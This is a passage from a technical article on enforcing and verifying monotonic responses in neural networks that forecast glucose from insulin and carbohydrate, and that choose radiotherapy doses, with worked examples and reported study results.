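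Both networks without sign constraints violated the requirement. At worst, 0.1 units more insulin raised the forecast by about 25 mg/dL. For the split network, the worst case involved the dose given 15 minutes before the latest reading and corresponds to a rise of 250 mg/dL per unit. In most adults, one unit lowers glucose by a few tens of mg/dL, so the predicted effect was in the wrong direction and several times too large.

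One counterexample had glucose readings of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77. Increasing one insulin dose from 0.09 to 0.2 units raised the forecast from 287 to 313 mg/dL. Kushner and colleagues acknowledged that real glucose seldom zigzags like this, so a critic could have dismissed the violation as an artefact of unrealistic inputs.

To answer that objection, the researchers repeated the search on 10,800 glucose traces taken from the patients' records, letting the solver choose only the insulin doses. The worst violations were nearly as large as before. The report's first example, in which the forecast rose to 207.7 mg/dL, comes from this second search, so its glucose trace is real but the solver chose its insulin doses. The researchers considered such small doses plausible for a patient with low glucose.

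The last two readings in that trace are 72 and 43 mg/dL, a drop of 29 in five minutes. The first search allowed at most 25, so its region excluded readings that a patient's sensor had recorded. Even if the split network had passed that search, the proof would not have covered this patient at this moment.

The sign-constrained network's weights guaranteed that it would have no violations, and the search found none. The network's forecasts also responded less to insulin than those of the other two networks. This may be because the training software holds an insulin weight at zero whenever fitting the records would give it the forbidden sign, and a network with all its insulin weights at zero would ignore insulin. The study did not compare the size of the response with insulin's true effect, so the weaker response could be more or less accurate.

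### Low glucose, large doses and the edge of the data

Kushner and colleagues then searched the low, normal and high glucose ranges separately, limiting the change between readings to at most 15 mg/dL. The two unconstrained networks violated the requirement in all three. The violations were smallest at high glucose and much larger at normal and low glucose, and a wrong sign is most dangerous when glucose is low.

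Low readings were rare in the records, so scarce data may explain part of the problem. It cannot explain all of it, because the violations were larger in the normal range (70 to 180 mg/dL), which contained 44% of the readings, than in the high range used in the search (180 to 300 mg/dL), which contained 32%. The researchers suggest that the kind of data also matters, because people take most of their correction doses at high glucose. More records of meal doses at normal glucose might not help and could strengthen the wrong association.

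Raising the limit on the tested dose from 5 to 10 units, nearly twice the largest dose in the data, did not change the worst case. The largest violations therefore occurred at small, familiar doses. A safety check that only flagged doses above the recorded maximum would have missed them. (The result does not show that the networks responded correctly between 5 and 10 units, only that any violations there were no larger.)

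These results make it hard to separate inputs "inside" the data from those "outside" it. Each glucose trace in the records comes with one insulin history and one outcome. Choosing a dose requires estimating what would have happened to the same patient, with the same trace, after a different dose. The records don't include that outcome, even if both doses are common and the trace was in the training set. To estimate the effect of the dose, the network has to compare that patient with others whose doses differed because of their own circumstances, such as an approaching meal.

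### A later check with meals among the inputs

Bagheri and colleagues gave their network the meal information that the 2020 networks lacked. They trained it on 20 simulated patients, using the past hour of glucose, insulin and meals to forecast the next 30 minutes. Its error was only 3.03 mg/dL. They then used formal verification to check requirements based on physiology, such as a limit on how fast glucose can change, and the network failed every one over the full range of the data.

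One requirement concerned insulin, but it limited the forecast rather than requiring monotonicity. After narrowing the input ranges, the researchers proved, for example, that the forecast is at most 230 mg/dL when recent glucose is between 211 and 220 and the latest reading includes a dose of 5 units. A network could meet this limit and still have the wrong sign, for instance if the dose raised its forecast from 215 to 225.

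The researchers chose the ranges and limits partly by trial and error, tightening them to make the proofs more likely to succeed. A larger network, with 128 and 64 neurons in its first two layers, passed some tests that the small one had failed, but it failed one that the small one had passed. One proof about the larger network took 16 days. The researchers knew of no tool that could check a broad range of properties in recurrent networks, which are common in glucose forecasting.

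### Training until the proof succeeds

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, used verification to produce monotone networks as well as to test them. Their check needs only one copy of the network because it finds the smallest slope directly. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0, w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, the slope in input $x_\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i k_i\, a_i\, w_{i\ell},$$

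where the switch $k_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. If the smallest value of this sum over the region is zero or more, the network is non-decreasing in $x_\ell$ there.

In the two-neuron example with $w=-15$, the first neuron adds 10 to the slope when active and the second adds $-30$. The second becomes active only above 3 units, where the first is already active, so the smallest slope is $10 - 30 = -20$. The program's constraints exclude the impossible case in which only the second neuron is active, which would give a slope of $-30$.

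Training alternates with this check. The network first trains with a penalty on negative slopes at 1,024 random points, newly drawn at each step from the whole region, not just from the training data. If the check fails, the penalty's weight increases tenfold and training resumes. Liu and colleagues had to modify the original penalty because it always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so the network came very close to being monotone but never was.

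The guarantee covers inputs that each fall between a lower and an upper limit. The designer could raise the upper limit for insulin above the doses in the records without new data, since neither the penalty nor the check uses outcomes.

The check took less than 4 seconds on a 48-core computer for networks with 100 neurons in the first layer. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 switches, but a solver that stops early can still give a lower bound on the slope. A bound of zero or more is enough to prove the sign constraint.

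Deeper networks are harder to verify because the slope involves the product of switches along every path from input to output, and three hidden layers of 20 neurons have 8,000 such paths. Liu and colleagues therefore divide a deep network into pairs of layers and check that each pair is monotone. This check can reject a monotone network in which two pairs both reverse the order, so the training penalty also applies to each pair. The two-copy method avoids the products and would need 120 switches for the same network, although that does not guarantee a quick answer.

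The method allows weights of either sign. In one certified network, 42,972 of 100,000 paths had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs could not have shown that the network was monotone. Allowing both signs improved accuracy on the COMPAS reoffending data from 67.3% with non-negative weights to 68.8%, but the newest built-in design in the earlier comparison reached 69.5%. On medical data, the predicted chance of chest disease had to rise with age and with the number of follow-up examinations. Accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 64.7% for non-negative weights and 65.4% for a deep lattice, but standard deviations of up to 1.6 points make those differences uncertain.

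Liu and colleagues also show why plots of response curves can mislead. For one person in the COMPAS data, the predicted risk rose with each of the four constrained inputs when only that input varied, but lowering several of them together also raised the predicted risk. Each plot varies one input and holds the others at that person's values, so none of the plots covers the combined change.

### Correcting each prediction

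*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* introduces a tool called COMET, which leaves a non-monotone network as it is and corrects its predictions one at a time. If the output should rise with the dose $u$, COMET can use either of two corrected curves, called envelopes:

$$f_{\text{upper}}(u) = \max_{u' \le u} f(u'), \qquad f_{\text{lower}}(u) = \min_{u' \ge u} f(u').$$

With all other inputs fixed, neither envelope falls as the dose rises. A higher dose only adds candidates to the maximum that defines the upper envelope, and it removes candidates from the minimum that defines the lower one.

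The search for the maximum or minimum needs limits, which can affect the predictions. The next table shows the predicted falls in glucose, in mg/dL, when each envelope is applied to the two-neuron network with $w=-15$ and the search runs from 0 to 5 units.

| Dose (units) | Network | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
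| 4 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| 5 | −20 | 20 | −20 |

Both envelopes are monotone, but the lower one is useless because it replaces every prediction at the doses the network had learned with the network's wrong prediction at 5 units, which is beyond the training data. Stopping the search at 3 units would leave the predictions at the learned doses unchanged. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better, which here would be the upper one.

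An envelope corrects the order of predictions but not necessarily their level. In the insulin counterexample, one envelope would lower the higher forecast to at most 181.4 mg/dL, and the other would raise the lower forecast to at least 207.7 mg/dL. Neither correction depends on which forecast was closer to the truth. For a patient whose last reading was 43 mg/dL, the envelope with the higher forecasts would be the more dangerous choice.

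The extra computation comes at prediction time, when a solver must search for a better candidate. The search took a few seconds on standard datasets, because it varies only the constrained inputs of one case. Finding the worst pair of inputs in the whole region took 48 minutes for a single constrained input. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network, and a program comparing 20 insulin doses would need 20 searches.

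The correction barely reduced accuracy. On a heart disease dataset, where predicted risk had to rise with blood pressure and cholesterol, accuracy stayed at 85%. COMET can also search for counterexamples starting from the training points and retrain the network on them. Together with the envelope, retraining gave 86% to 87%, a gain well within the variation between data splits. Retraining alone removed 62% of the counterexamples in the test data on average, so the envelope was still necessary for a guarantee. COMET starts from training points partly because an arbitrary counterexample may be unlike any real case, a weakness Kushner and colleagues also found in their first search.

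### Other proofs, and advances in 2025 and 2026

Banks also need this kind of proof, since regulators expect credit models to behave plausibly. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Xu, Vaughan and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2021), uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions. Its algorithm moves between neighbouring regions and can check the slopes in each. It finds every place where a violation occurs, not just the worst one. But the number of regions grows quickly, and a network with two inputs and 20 neurons already had 91.

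Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, developed a method that also works for smooth activations. It evaluates the slope at a set of points and uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how fast the slope can change around them. If the slope is 0.5 at some point and can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance of $0.5/10 = 0.05$ from that point. When these neighbourhoods cover the whole region, the network is monotone there.

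Covering an interval of length 1 with neighbourhoods of that size takes at least ten points. Covering a box with 14 inputs, as many as the insulin networks had, takes at least $10^{14}$. The method also cannot certify a flat stretch, because a slope of zero gives a neighbourhood of size zero. Polo-Molina and colleagues note that the same approach could certify convexity by using the second derivative instead of the slope.

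All these checks become computationally demanding because checking monotonicity in ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Wurm (2026) gives a new proof of this in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no method can quickly settle the question for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For any logical formula of a standard kind, one can build a small ReLU network $g(z)$ with outputs between 0 and 1 that is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 if some assignment does. Now add an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and compute

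$$M(z,t) = \max(0,\; g(z) - t).$$

This output falls as $t$ rises wherever $g(z)$ is positive. The network is therefore non-decreasing in $t$ only if $g$ is zero everywhere, so a fast monotonicity check would also solve any such puzzle quickly.

Wurm concludes that existing tools for verifying other properties of ReLU networks can also check monotonicity, since the problems are equally hard. Wurm also concludes that building the constraint into the architecture is reasonable, because it replaces a hard search with a simple rule about the network's form. Checking monotonicity is harder for sigmoid networks than for ReLU networks.

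Faster tools compute bounds that are certain to contain the exact answer, rather than the answer itself. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends a standard technique of this kind from a network's outputs to its slopes. The paper is about the safety of control systems, but a lower bound of zero or more on a slope also proves monotonicity. If the lower bound is negative, the result is inconclusive, though splitting the input region into smaller parts may give a tighter bound. Size is still an obstacle to neural network verification in general, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that networks become a challenge at a few million neurons.

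Other recent work treats monotonicity as a means of proving something else. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds a network as the difference of two non-decreasing parts, $f = \Phi_+ - \Phi_-$. If every input lies between the corresponding entries of $a$ and $b$, then

$$\Phi_+(a) - \Phi_-(b) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \Phi_+(b) - \Phi_-(a).$$

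Evaluating each part at two corners of the box bounds the output throughout the box, and is orders of magnitude faster than CROWN, a widely used verification method. Alavi and colleagues applied a related idea to whole systems and certified the safety of a simulated network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Their proof depends on the system itself being monotone.

The same principle could simplify safety checks on a sign-constrained glucose network. Suppose a designer wants to prove that, for a given patient history, no single insulin dose of up to 5 units leads to a forecast below 70 mg/dL. The forecast never rises with insulin, so it is lowest at 5 units, and the designer only needs to evaluate the network once, at that dose. The proof applies only to the forecast, and the patient's actual glucose could still fall below 70 mg/dL.

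## Glucose forecasts trained with a penalty for wrong-signed responses

Many glucose forecasters are recurrent networks, which process a patient's history one step at a time and are hard to verify. A penalty for wrong-signed responses is easier to apply than a proof or a special architecture. It needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any design and doesn't restrict the signs of the weights.

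### What a penalty measures

For a forecast $f(u, z)$ that should not rise with the insulin dose $u$, training might minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max\left(0,\; f(u_j + \delta, z_j) - f(u_j, z_j)\right).$$

Each term compares two forecasts for the same history $z_j$, one with slightly more insulin. The term is zero if the extra insulin does not raise the forecast, and otherwise equals the size of the rise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce any such rise. The $n$ samples can be training examples or points from any region the designer chooses.

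A penalty of zero means only that these $n$ comparisons came out right. Suppose a network has learned the forecast

$$f(u) = 200 - 10u - 5\sin(2\pi u),$$

and training checks the slope at whole-unit doses. The slope there is about −41 mg/dL per unit, so the penalty is zero. Yet the forecast rises from 192.5 mg/dL at 0.25 units to 197.5 at 0.75 units. Checking more doses would catch this wave but could miss a faster one. Ruling out every wave requires a limit on how quickly the slope can change between samples, like the bound that Polo-Molina and colleagues used in their proofs.

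Penalties can also fail at the sampled points. With a finite $\lambda$, training may leave a small violation that improves the fit. Once the network satisfies the constraint, the penalty stops influencing the weights, so further fitting can bring the violation back. Wiedemann and colleagues call this constraint drift. They trained networks on 100 noisy observations of a curve that should rise but slopes slightly downward in the middle, so the data conflicted with the constraint. They checked the slope at 200 points during training and at 10,000 in a later test.

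Only 2 of 100 networks trained with the penalty passed the later test. The penalised networks violated the constraint at 0.6% of the points on average, compared with 24% for networks trained without a penalty. All 100 networks with the built-in design of Sartor and colleagues were monotone, and they fitted the data slightly better than the penalised ones. Violations were larger when the penalty was applied to a network made of sine waves, which can bend more sharply. In one such run, the penalty fell almost to zero while the curve still sloped the wrong way between the sampled points.

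### Neural slack variables

The slack-variable method gives training a target that remains after the violations have gone. Let $c(x)$ be the quantity that must not be negative, such as the slope of a curve that should rise. A second network $s(x)$ can produce only positive outputs, because its last step squares a number and adds a tiny margin. In its basic form, the method trains both networks together with the extra term

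$$\frac{\rho}{2}\,\text{average of } \left(c(x) - s(x)\right)^2.$$

If $s$ could take any permitted value at each point, it would equal $c$ wherever $c$ was already valid, and the term would reduce to an ordinary squared penalty. A small network cannot match $c$ exactly, so the remaining difference still pushes the slope towards a valid curve.

This removed every measured violation in all 100 runs on the rising curve, with a slightly worse fit than the penalty gave. The size of the second network matters, however. In one test, a very large second network collapsed to zero, which forced the main network towards a useless constant prediction.

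The method also becomes less reliable as the number of inputs grows. In the convexity experiment described earlier, training checked 10,000 newly drawn points at each step, and the final test used 10 million. The table shows how many runs had no violations and the average number of violations per million test points.

| Inputs | Penalty: clean runs | Penalty: violations per million | Slack variables: clean runs | Slack variables: violations per million |
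|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 5 | 330 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 1,300 | 3 of 5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 2,900 | 0 of 5 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 of 5 | 6,000 | 0 of 5 | 99 |

Ten thousand evenly spaced points put 100 points along each side of a square, but only about six along each side of a five-dimensional cube. Other factors matter besides the number of inputs. In an option-pricing task with 34 inputs, slack variables left no measured violations, even for simulated market conditions outside the training set, while the penalty left violations at about 0.05% of the points. Wiedemann and colleagues note, however, that the method does not certify the points between those they tested.

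### Personal forecasters for 25 people

Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, tested a penalty for wrong-signed responses on records from 13 people with type 1 diabetes in a Manchester study and 12 in OhioT1DM, a research dataset. They settled on their method using the Manchester records before applying it to the Ohio ones. They used a separate LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for each person. It read six hours of history and predicted glucose five minutes ahead. To forecast two hours ahead, they fed each prediction back into the network as if it were a sensor reading, for 24 steps.

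The insulin penalty was

$$L_{\text{ins}} = \text{average of } \max\left(0,\; f(X_{1.5 \times \text{IOB}}) - f(X)\right),$$

where $X$ is a six-hour window from the training data and IOB is insulin on board. The comparison window has 1.5 times as much insulin on board at every step. A matching penalty required more carbohydrate to raise the forecast, and both had a weight of 0.1. Bolus doses reached the network only through insulin on board, so the dose and the active insulin could not contradict each other. But multiplying by 1.5 hardly changes a window in which almost no insulin is active. The penalty therefore did little to constrain the response to the first dose after a long gap.

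The researchers tested the networks with a different change. They took ten windows from the last fifth of each person's record, added 2, 4, 6, 10 or 15 units to the insulin on board at the start of the forecast, and forecast glucose over the next two hours. They then fitted a straight line to the average change in glucose at each dose. Its slope should be negative. The largest dose, 15 units, was near the 95th percentile of recorded boluses.

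Some networks were also trained with masking, which randomly hid glucose readings to make them rely more on insulin and carbohydrate. The table gives the average slopes in mg/dL per unit.

| Training | Manchester | Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and masking | −5.24 | −3.37 |
| Masking without the penalty | +0.07 | +1.70 |
| Neither | −1.98 | −0.52 |
| Penalty without masking | −7.06 | −7.27 |

In the main comparison (the first two rows), 6 of the 13 Manchester participants and 5 of the 12 Ohio participants had networks with a wrong-signed slope when trained without the penalty. With the penalty, one Manchester participant and no Ohio participants did, so penalising the error throughout training does not guarantee its absence. In simulated overdoses of 15 units for two participants, the networks trained without the penalty predicted that glucose would rise above 180 mg/dL.

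The plain LSTM in the third row had the right sign on average, although the networks for three people in each group had the wrong sign. So the positive slopes in the second row do not show what an ordinary network would learn. Masking moved the slope 2 to 4 mg/dL per unit in the wrong direction, with or without the penalty, possibly because active insulin is a clue to high glucose that becomes more useful when the glucose readings are hidden. The penalty moved the slope 5 to 7 mg/dL per unit in the right direction and worked best without masking.

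The carbohydrate penalty was also effective but imperfect. The researchers tested four meal sizes, giving three increases from one size to the next. In Manchester, an average of 0.94 of the three increases failed to raise the forecast without the penalty, compared with 0.11 with it. In Ohio, the averages were 0.90 without the penalty and 0.15 with it.

### The cost in accuracy

The next table gives the root-mean-square errors in mg/dL at three forecasting horizons.

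| Forecast | Manchester: 5 / 60 / 120 min | Ohio: 5 / 60 / 120 min |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and masking | 8.2 / 46.3 / 69.3 | 13.2 / 52.1 / 72.5 |
| Masking without the penalty | 8.5 / 45.5 / 66.4 | 13.7 / 51.7 / 73.0 |
| Neither | 6.6 / 43.0 / 64.2 | 5.9 / 40.2 / 67.9 |
| Penalty without masking | 6.9 / 49.0 / 75.0 | 6.3 / 54.5 / 88.1 |
| Repeating the latest reading | 6.6 / 41.1 / 58.9 | 6.7 / 39.5 / 58.4 |

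The network with both the penalty and masking was less accurate than the plain one at every horizon. The table suggests that masking caused the short-term loss of accuracy, though Ibrahim and colleagues attribute it to the constraint. At five minutes, the penalty alone added only 0.3 to 0.4 mg/dL to the plain network's error. At two hours, it added 11 mg/dL in Manchester and 20 in Ohio, so the networks with the steepest response to insulin were also the least accurate at that horizon.

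Repeating the latest reading was more accurate than every network at 60 and 120 minutes in both groups, even though this method predicts no response to insulin. This was partly because the networks had trained on single steps, and their errors built up over the 24 steps of a two-hour forecast. When the researchers trained the plain network on its own repeated forecasts, its two-hour error fell to 60.1 mg/dL in Manchester and 63.5 mg/dL in Ohio, but repeating the latest reading still had a lower error. They limit this conclusion to personal recurrent networks that reuse their own predictions, because they didn't test networks that forecast two hours ahead directly.

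### A correct sign with a weak response

The Manchester records include each participant's insulin sensitivity, the fall in glucose expected from one unit of insulin. It averaged 32.1 mg/dL and ranged from 14.0 to 72.7. The slope of −5.24 is about a sixth of that average in size. The gap is partly because insulin sensitivity describes the full effect of a dose, while the test stopped after two hours. By the study's formula for insulin on board, 51% of a dose ($e^{-120/180}$) is still active then. If about half the effect has occurred, glucose should have fallen by roughly 16 mg/dL per unit, three times the predicted fall. This estimate is rough because the formula ignores the delay before insulin starts to act.

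People who were more sensitive to insulin did not have clearly steeper slopes either (rank correlation 0.16, p = 0.60). Ibrahim and colleagues warn that their audit tests only the direction of the response, and that a steeper slope is not evidence of a realistic one.

A dosing program would need the size of the response as well as its sign. If it had to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL within two hours and relied on a slope of −5.24 mg/dL per unit, it would choose 11.5 units. In a person with average sensitivity, that dose would eventually lower glucose by about 370 mg/dL, a severe overdose. A network with the right sign but too weak a response can therefore lead a program to give far too much insulin, whereas the wrong-signed network in the study by Prendin and colleagues led a program to give none.

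### When forecasts become inputs

A correct sign at one step does not guarantee a correct sign after several. Consider a model that predicts the next glucose value from the last two readings and the insulin $i_t$ acting at that step:

$$\hat g_{t+1} = 60 + g_t - 0.5\,g_{t-1} - 10\,i_t.$$

More insulin always lowers the next prediction. Suppose glucose has been steady at 120 mg/dL and one unit of insulin acts only during the first step.

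| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without insulin | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Forecast with one unit | 110 | 110 | 115 | 120 | 122.5 | 122.5 |

From the fifth step, the model predicts that insulin has raised glucose. To see why, let $e_k$ be the effect of the dose on the forecast $k$ steps ahead. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the model's slopes in the latest and the previous reading, and let $b_k \le 0$ be the direct effect of insulin acting at that step. Then

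$$e_k = a_1 e_{k-1} + a_2 e_{k-2} + b_k, \qquad e_0 = e_{-1} = 0.$$

If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both nonnegative, every term on the right is zero or negative, so the effect can never become positive. In the example $a_2 = -0.5$, so an earlier fall in glucose pushes a later forecast up. Insulin that stays active for hours makes more of the $b_k$ negative, which can delay the reversal but is not guaranteed to prevent it. In a neural network the slopes change with the inputs, but the same products appear at each step.

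Wang, Gao and Pajic (2020) state in *Deep Learning for Stable Monotone Dynamical Systems* that a dynamical system is monotone exactly when its one-step function is non-decreasing in every entry of the state. Monotone means that if one starting state is at least as high as another in every entry, it remains so at all later times. A glucose model's state includes past readings, so a monotone model's forecast must never fall when a past reading rises. If the one-step forecast also never rises with insulin, extra insulin cannot raise the forecast, however many steps ahead it looks.

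The penalty used by Ibrahim and colleagues does not restrict the response to past glucose. A constraint on the weights, like that of Kushner and colleagues, would hold at every step of a repeated forecast, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. The effect accumulated over those steps could still have the wrong sign, however, because that design leaves the weights on past glucose unconstrained. Kushner and colleagues avoided this by predicting an hour ahead in a single step.

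Requiring the forecast to rise with every past reading has a cost. Suppose two people are both at 120 mg/dL now, but five minutes ago one was at 100 and the other at 140. The first person's glucose is rising, so a good forecast is higher for that person, even though the older reading was lower. One remedy is to describe the state by the current level $g_t$ and the trend $d_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$. A model that continues half the trend is

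$$g_{t+1} = g_t + 0.5\,d_t - 10\,i_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = 0.5\,d_t - 10\,i_t.$$

Neither equation has a negative coefficient on the level or the trend, so the insulin effect keeps its sign. The earlier model fails even in this form, because its next trend is $60 - 0.5\,g_t + 0.5\,d_t - 10\,i_t$, which falls as the level rises.

A monotonicity constraint can improve or worsen long forecasts. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a simulated biochemical system that was monotone and ran them for 3,500 steps. When the networks used only the current state, the constraint reduced the relative error from 2.24 to 0.63. When they used the last 100 states, it increased the error from 0.038 to 0.175. The error fell to 0.033 when the constrained network was also trained to settle towards a stable state. Batch normalisation caused the networks to violate monotonicity occasionally.

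### Guidance from a physiological equation

Zhang and colleagues predict glucose 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead directly, so their network never reuses its own forecasts. Instead of penalising wrong-signed responses, they penalise disagreement with a simple equation for glucose $G$:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -k\,(G - G_b) - S\,\text{IOB} + c\,\text{COB}.$$

In the equation, glucose returns towards a personal level $G_b$, active insulin lowers it, and carbohydrate on board (COB), the estimated amount still being absorbed, raises it. The coefficients $S$ and $c$ cannot be negative. Training fits the equation and a convolutional network together for each person, minimising the network's squared error plus the squared difference between its forecast and the equation's. Only the network makes the final prediction.

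This penalty, too, applies only at recorded inputs. Two models can match at those inputs and still respond differently to an extra dose. The two parts of the training objective also usually pushed the network's weights in nearly opposite directions.

In the two-unit correction test described earlier, the forecast fell or stayed the same in a median of 85% of cases, compared with 71% for the same network trained without the equation. Adding 20 g of carbohydrate at 80 mg/dL or below raised the forecast or left it unchanged in 100% of cases, but the other networks did almost as well, so the equation accounts for little of that result. Directly increasing insulin on board by two units lowered the forecast or left it unchanged in only 57% of cases.

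The responses were also small, with the two-unit correction lowering the median 60-minute forecast by 3.9 mg/dL. The equation alone gave responses of the right sign in every test, but with basal insulin records its average error at 30 minutes was 18.9 mg/dL, compared with 16.2 for the guided network. Guidance did not clearly reduce accuracy, since no other network had a significantly lower error at any horizon. Without basal records, the guided network was the most accurate at 30 and 60 minutes.

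### A sign constraint for every dose

*Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a condition that covers all doses. Its model, for people who inject insulin several times a day, uses recent readings, the insulin dose and any carbohydrate to predict the change in glucose over the next 15 minutes after a meal dose, or the next hour after a night-time basal dose.

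The prediction is a straight-line function of the inputs plus a curved correction learned from the data. Let $a_u$ be the slope of the straight line in the dose. The slope of the correction can never exceed

$$B = \frac{\sigma^2 e^{-1/2}}{\ell}\sqrt{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\alpha_i$ are their weights, $\sigma$ sets the size of the correction and $\ell$ sets how gradually it changes with dose. Training requires $a_u < -B$, so the straight line outweighs the correction at every dose and the predicted change always falls with insulin. The Lipschitz design of Kitouni and colleagues works in a similar way. Far above the recorded doses the correction fades, leaving a straight line with slope $a_u$. That slope has the right sign, but because $B$ is a cautious limit, the condition can force the line to be steeper than the data suggest.

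Cai and colleagues forecast several hours ahead by feeding predictions back into the model. They don't constrain the response to past glucose, so the guarantee covers only a single step. In records from 40 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2, nearly 100% of the constrained model's predictions were physiologically sound, compared with 67.8% (type 1) and 59.4% (type 2) for the same kind of model without the constraint. The constraint also improved accuracy. In type 2 diabetes, the average error after meals fell from 41.3 to 34.2 mg/dL. A correct constraint helps most when data are scarce, and the model started with only two days of data per patient.

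A dosing program then used the forecasts to choose doses, penalizing low glucose more heavily than high glucose. In a simulator with ten virtual adults, the program kept glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for a median of 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% for a standard dose calculator. When basal insulin was 20% too low, the figures were 84.7% and 71.7%. When basal insulin was 10% too high, the two figures were almost equal.

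For the hospital patients, the program's meal doses were within 20% of the doctors' doses in 65% of decisions for type 1 diabetes and 73% for type 2. The program limits each change to 3 units and penalizes departures from the previous dose, so it would often agree with doctors who adjust doses gradually, even if its forecasts were poor. No patient received the recommended doses, so these results do not show whether those doses would have improved the patients' glucose.

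## Radiotherapy: dose, tumour control and injury

More radiation raises both the chance of controlling the tumour and the chance of injuring healthy tissue, so the best dose is a compromise between the two. A program that recommends doses therefore needs response curves for tumour control and injury that both rise with dose.

Niraula, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)*, built such a program for a decision that doctors make partway through treatment. In their lung cancer data, patients received about 20 daily doses, called fractions. Doctors then re-examined them and chose the size of the last 10. Liver cancer patients received three much larger fractions, waited a month, and then received two more. ARCliDS considers 1.5 to 4 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed radiation) per fraction for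 the lung and 1 to 15 Gy for the liver. It scores each dose by

$$r = p_{\text{control}}\,(1 - p_{\text{injury}}),$$

with bonus points for meeting targets, such as lung tumour control above 70% with injury below 17.2%.

The next table uses invented probabilities to show what happens if the injury curve has the wrong sign.

| Dose per fraction (Gy) | Tumour control | Injury, rising | Score | Injury, falling | Score |
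|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40% | 5% | 0.38 | 30% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.45 | 25% | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 60% | 20% | 0.48 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 70% | 35% | 0.46 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 0.32 | 10% | 0.72 |

The program chooses 2.5 Gy with the rising injury curve and 4 Gy, the largest dose allowed, with the falling one. The true risk of injury at 4 Gy is 60%. The two curves agree at 2.5 Gy, so outcomes at that dose could not show which curve is correct.

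### From prescribed dose to absorbed dose

ARCliDS describes each patient by 13 features, selected from 297 for lung cancer and 110 for liver cancer. The lung features include signalling proteins in the blood, measurements from tumour scans, genetic variants, and the radiation absorbed by the tumour and by the lungs. Absorbed radiation varies within an organ, so the program summarises it as a generalised equivalent uniform dose,

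$$g = \left(\sum_i v_i D_i^{\,a}\right)^{1/a},$$

where $v_i$ is the share of the organ that absorbs dose $D_i$. An earlier version of the system, which Niraula, Jamaluddin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Quantum deep reinforcement learning for clinical decision support in oncology*, set $a=1$ for the lungs, which gives the ordinary average. For tumours it used $a=-10$, which gives more weight to the parts that receive least. If half a tumour absorbs 50 Gy and half absorbs 60 Gy, $g$ is 52.8 Gy.

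A transition model then predicts $g$ at the end of treatment for each possible size of the remaining fractions. In developing ARCliDS, Niraula and colleagues found that a deep network did not always predict more absorbed radiation when the prescribed dose rose. They replaced it with a radiobiological formula, in which a fraction of size $d$ contributes in proportion to

$$\phi(d) = d\left(1 + \frac{d}{\alpha/\beta}\right).$$

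The constant $\alpha/\beta$ depends on the tissue. The slope of $\phi$ is $1 + 2d/(\alpha/\beta)$, which is always positive. If $n_1$ fractions of size $d_1$ have produced an absorbed dose $g_{\text{mid}}$, then $n_2$ further fractions of size $d_2$ bring it to

$$g_{\text{end}} = g_{\text{mid}}\left(1 + \frac{n_2\,\phi(d_2)}{n_1\,\phi(d_1)}\right).$$

Suppose that after 20 fractions of 2 Gy the tumour has absorbed 40 Gy and the lungs 12 Gy. With the 2021 study's $\alpha/\beta$ values of 10 Gy for tumour and 4 Gy for lung, ten more fractions of 2 Gy bring these doses to 60 and 18 Gy, while ten fractions of 3 Gy bring them to 72.5 and 22.5 Gy.

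ARCliDS continues the formula as a straight line above a threshold fraction size. The published equation drops suddenly at the threshold, which would break monotonicity, but the drop is probably a misprint.

### How a constraint can weaken an effect

In their 2021 study, Niraula and colleagues first tried to keep the deep network by training it under a monotonicity constraint. The network obeyed the constraint, but its predicted trend in absorbed dose was flatter than they expected, so they switched to a formula too.

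A constraint can have this effect in at least two ways. For example, if training penalises slopes with the wrong sign, shrinking the whole response to a tenth of its size also shrinks every violation to a tenth. The shrinkage reduces accuracy only slightly when the doses in the data are similar, as most were in the insulin records.

The other way arises when the data themselves slope in the wrong direction. Suppose a straight line with slope $b$ is fitted to outcomes at doses $d_i$, and the best unconstrained slope is $\hat b = -2$. With the best intercept for each slope, the squared error is

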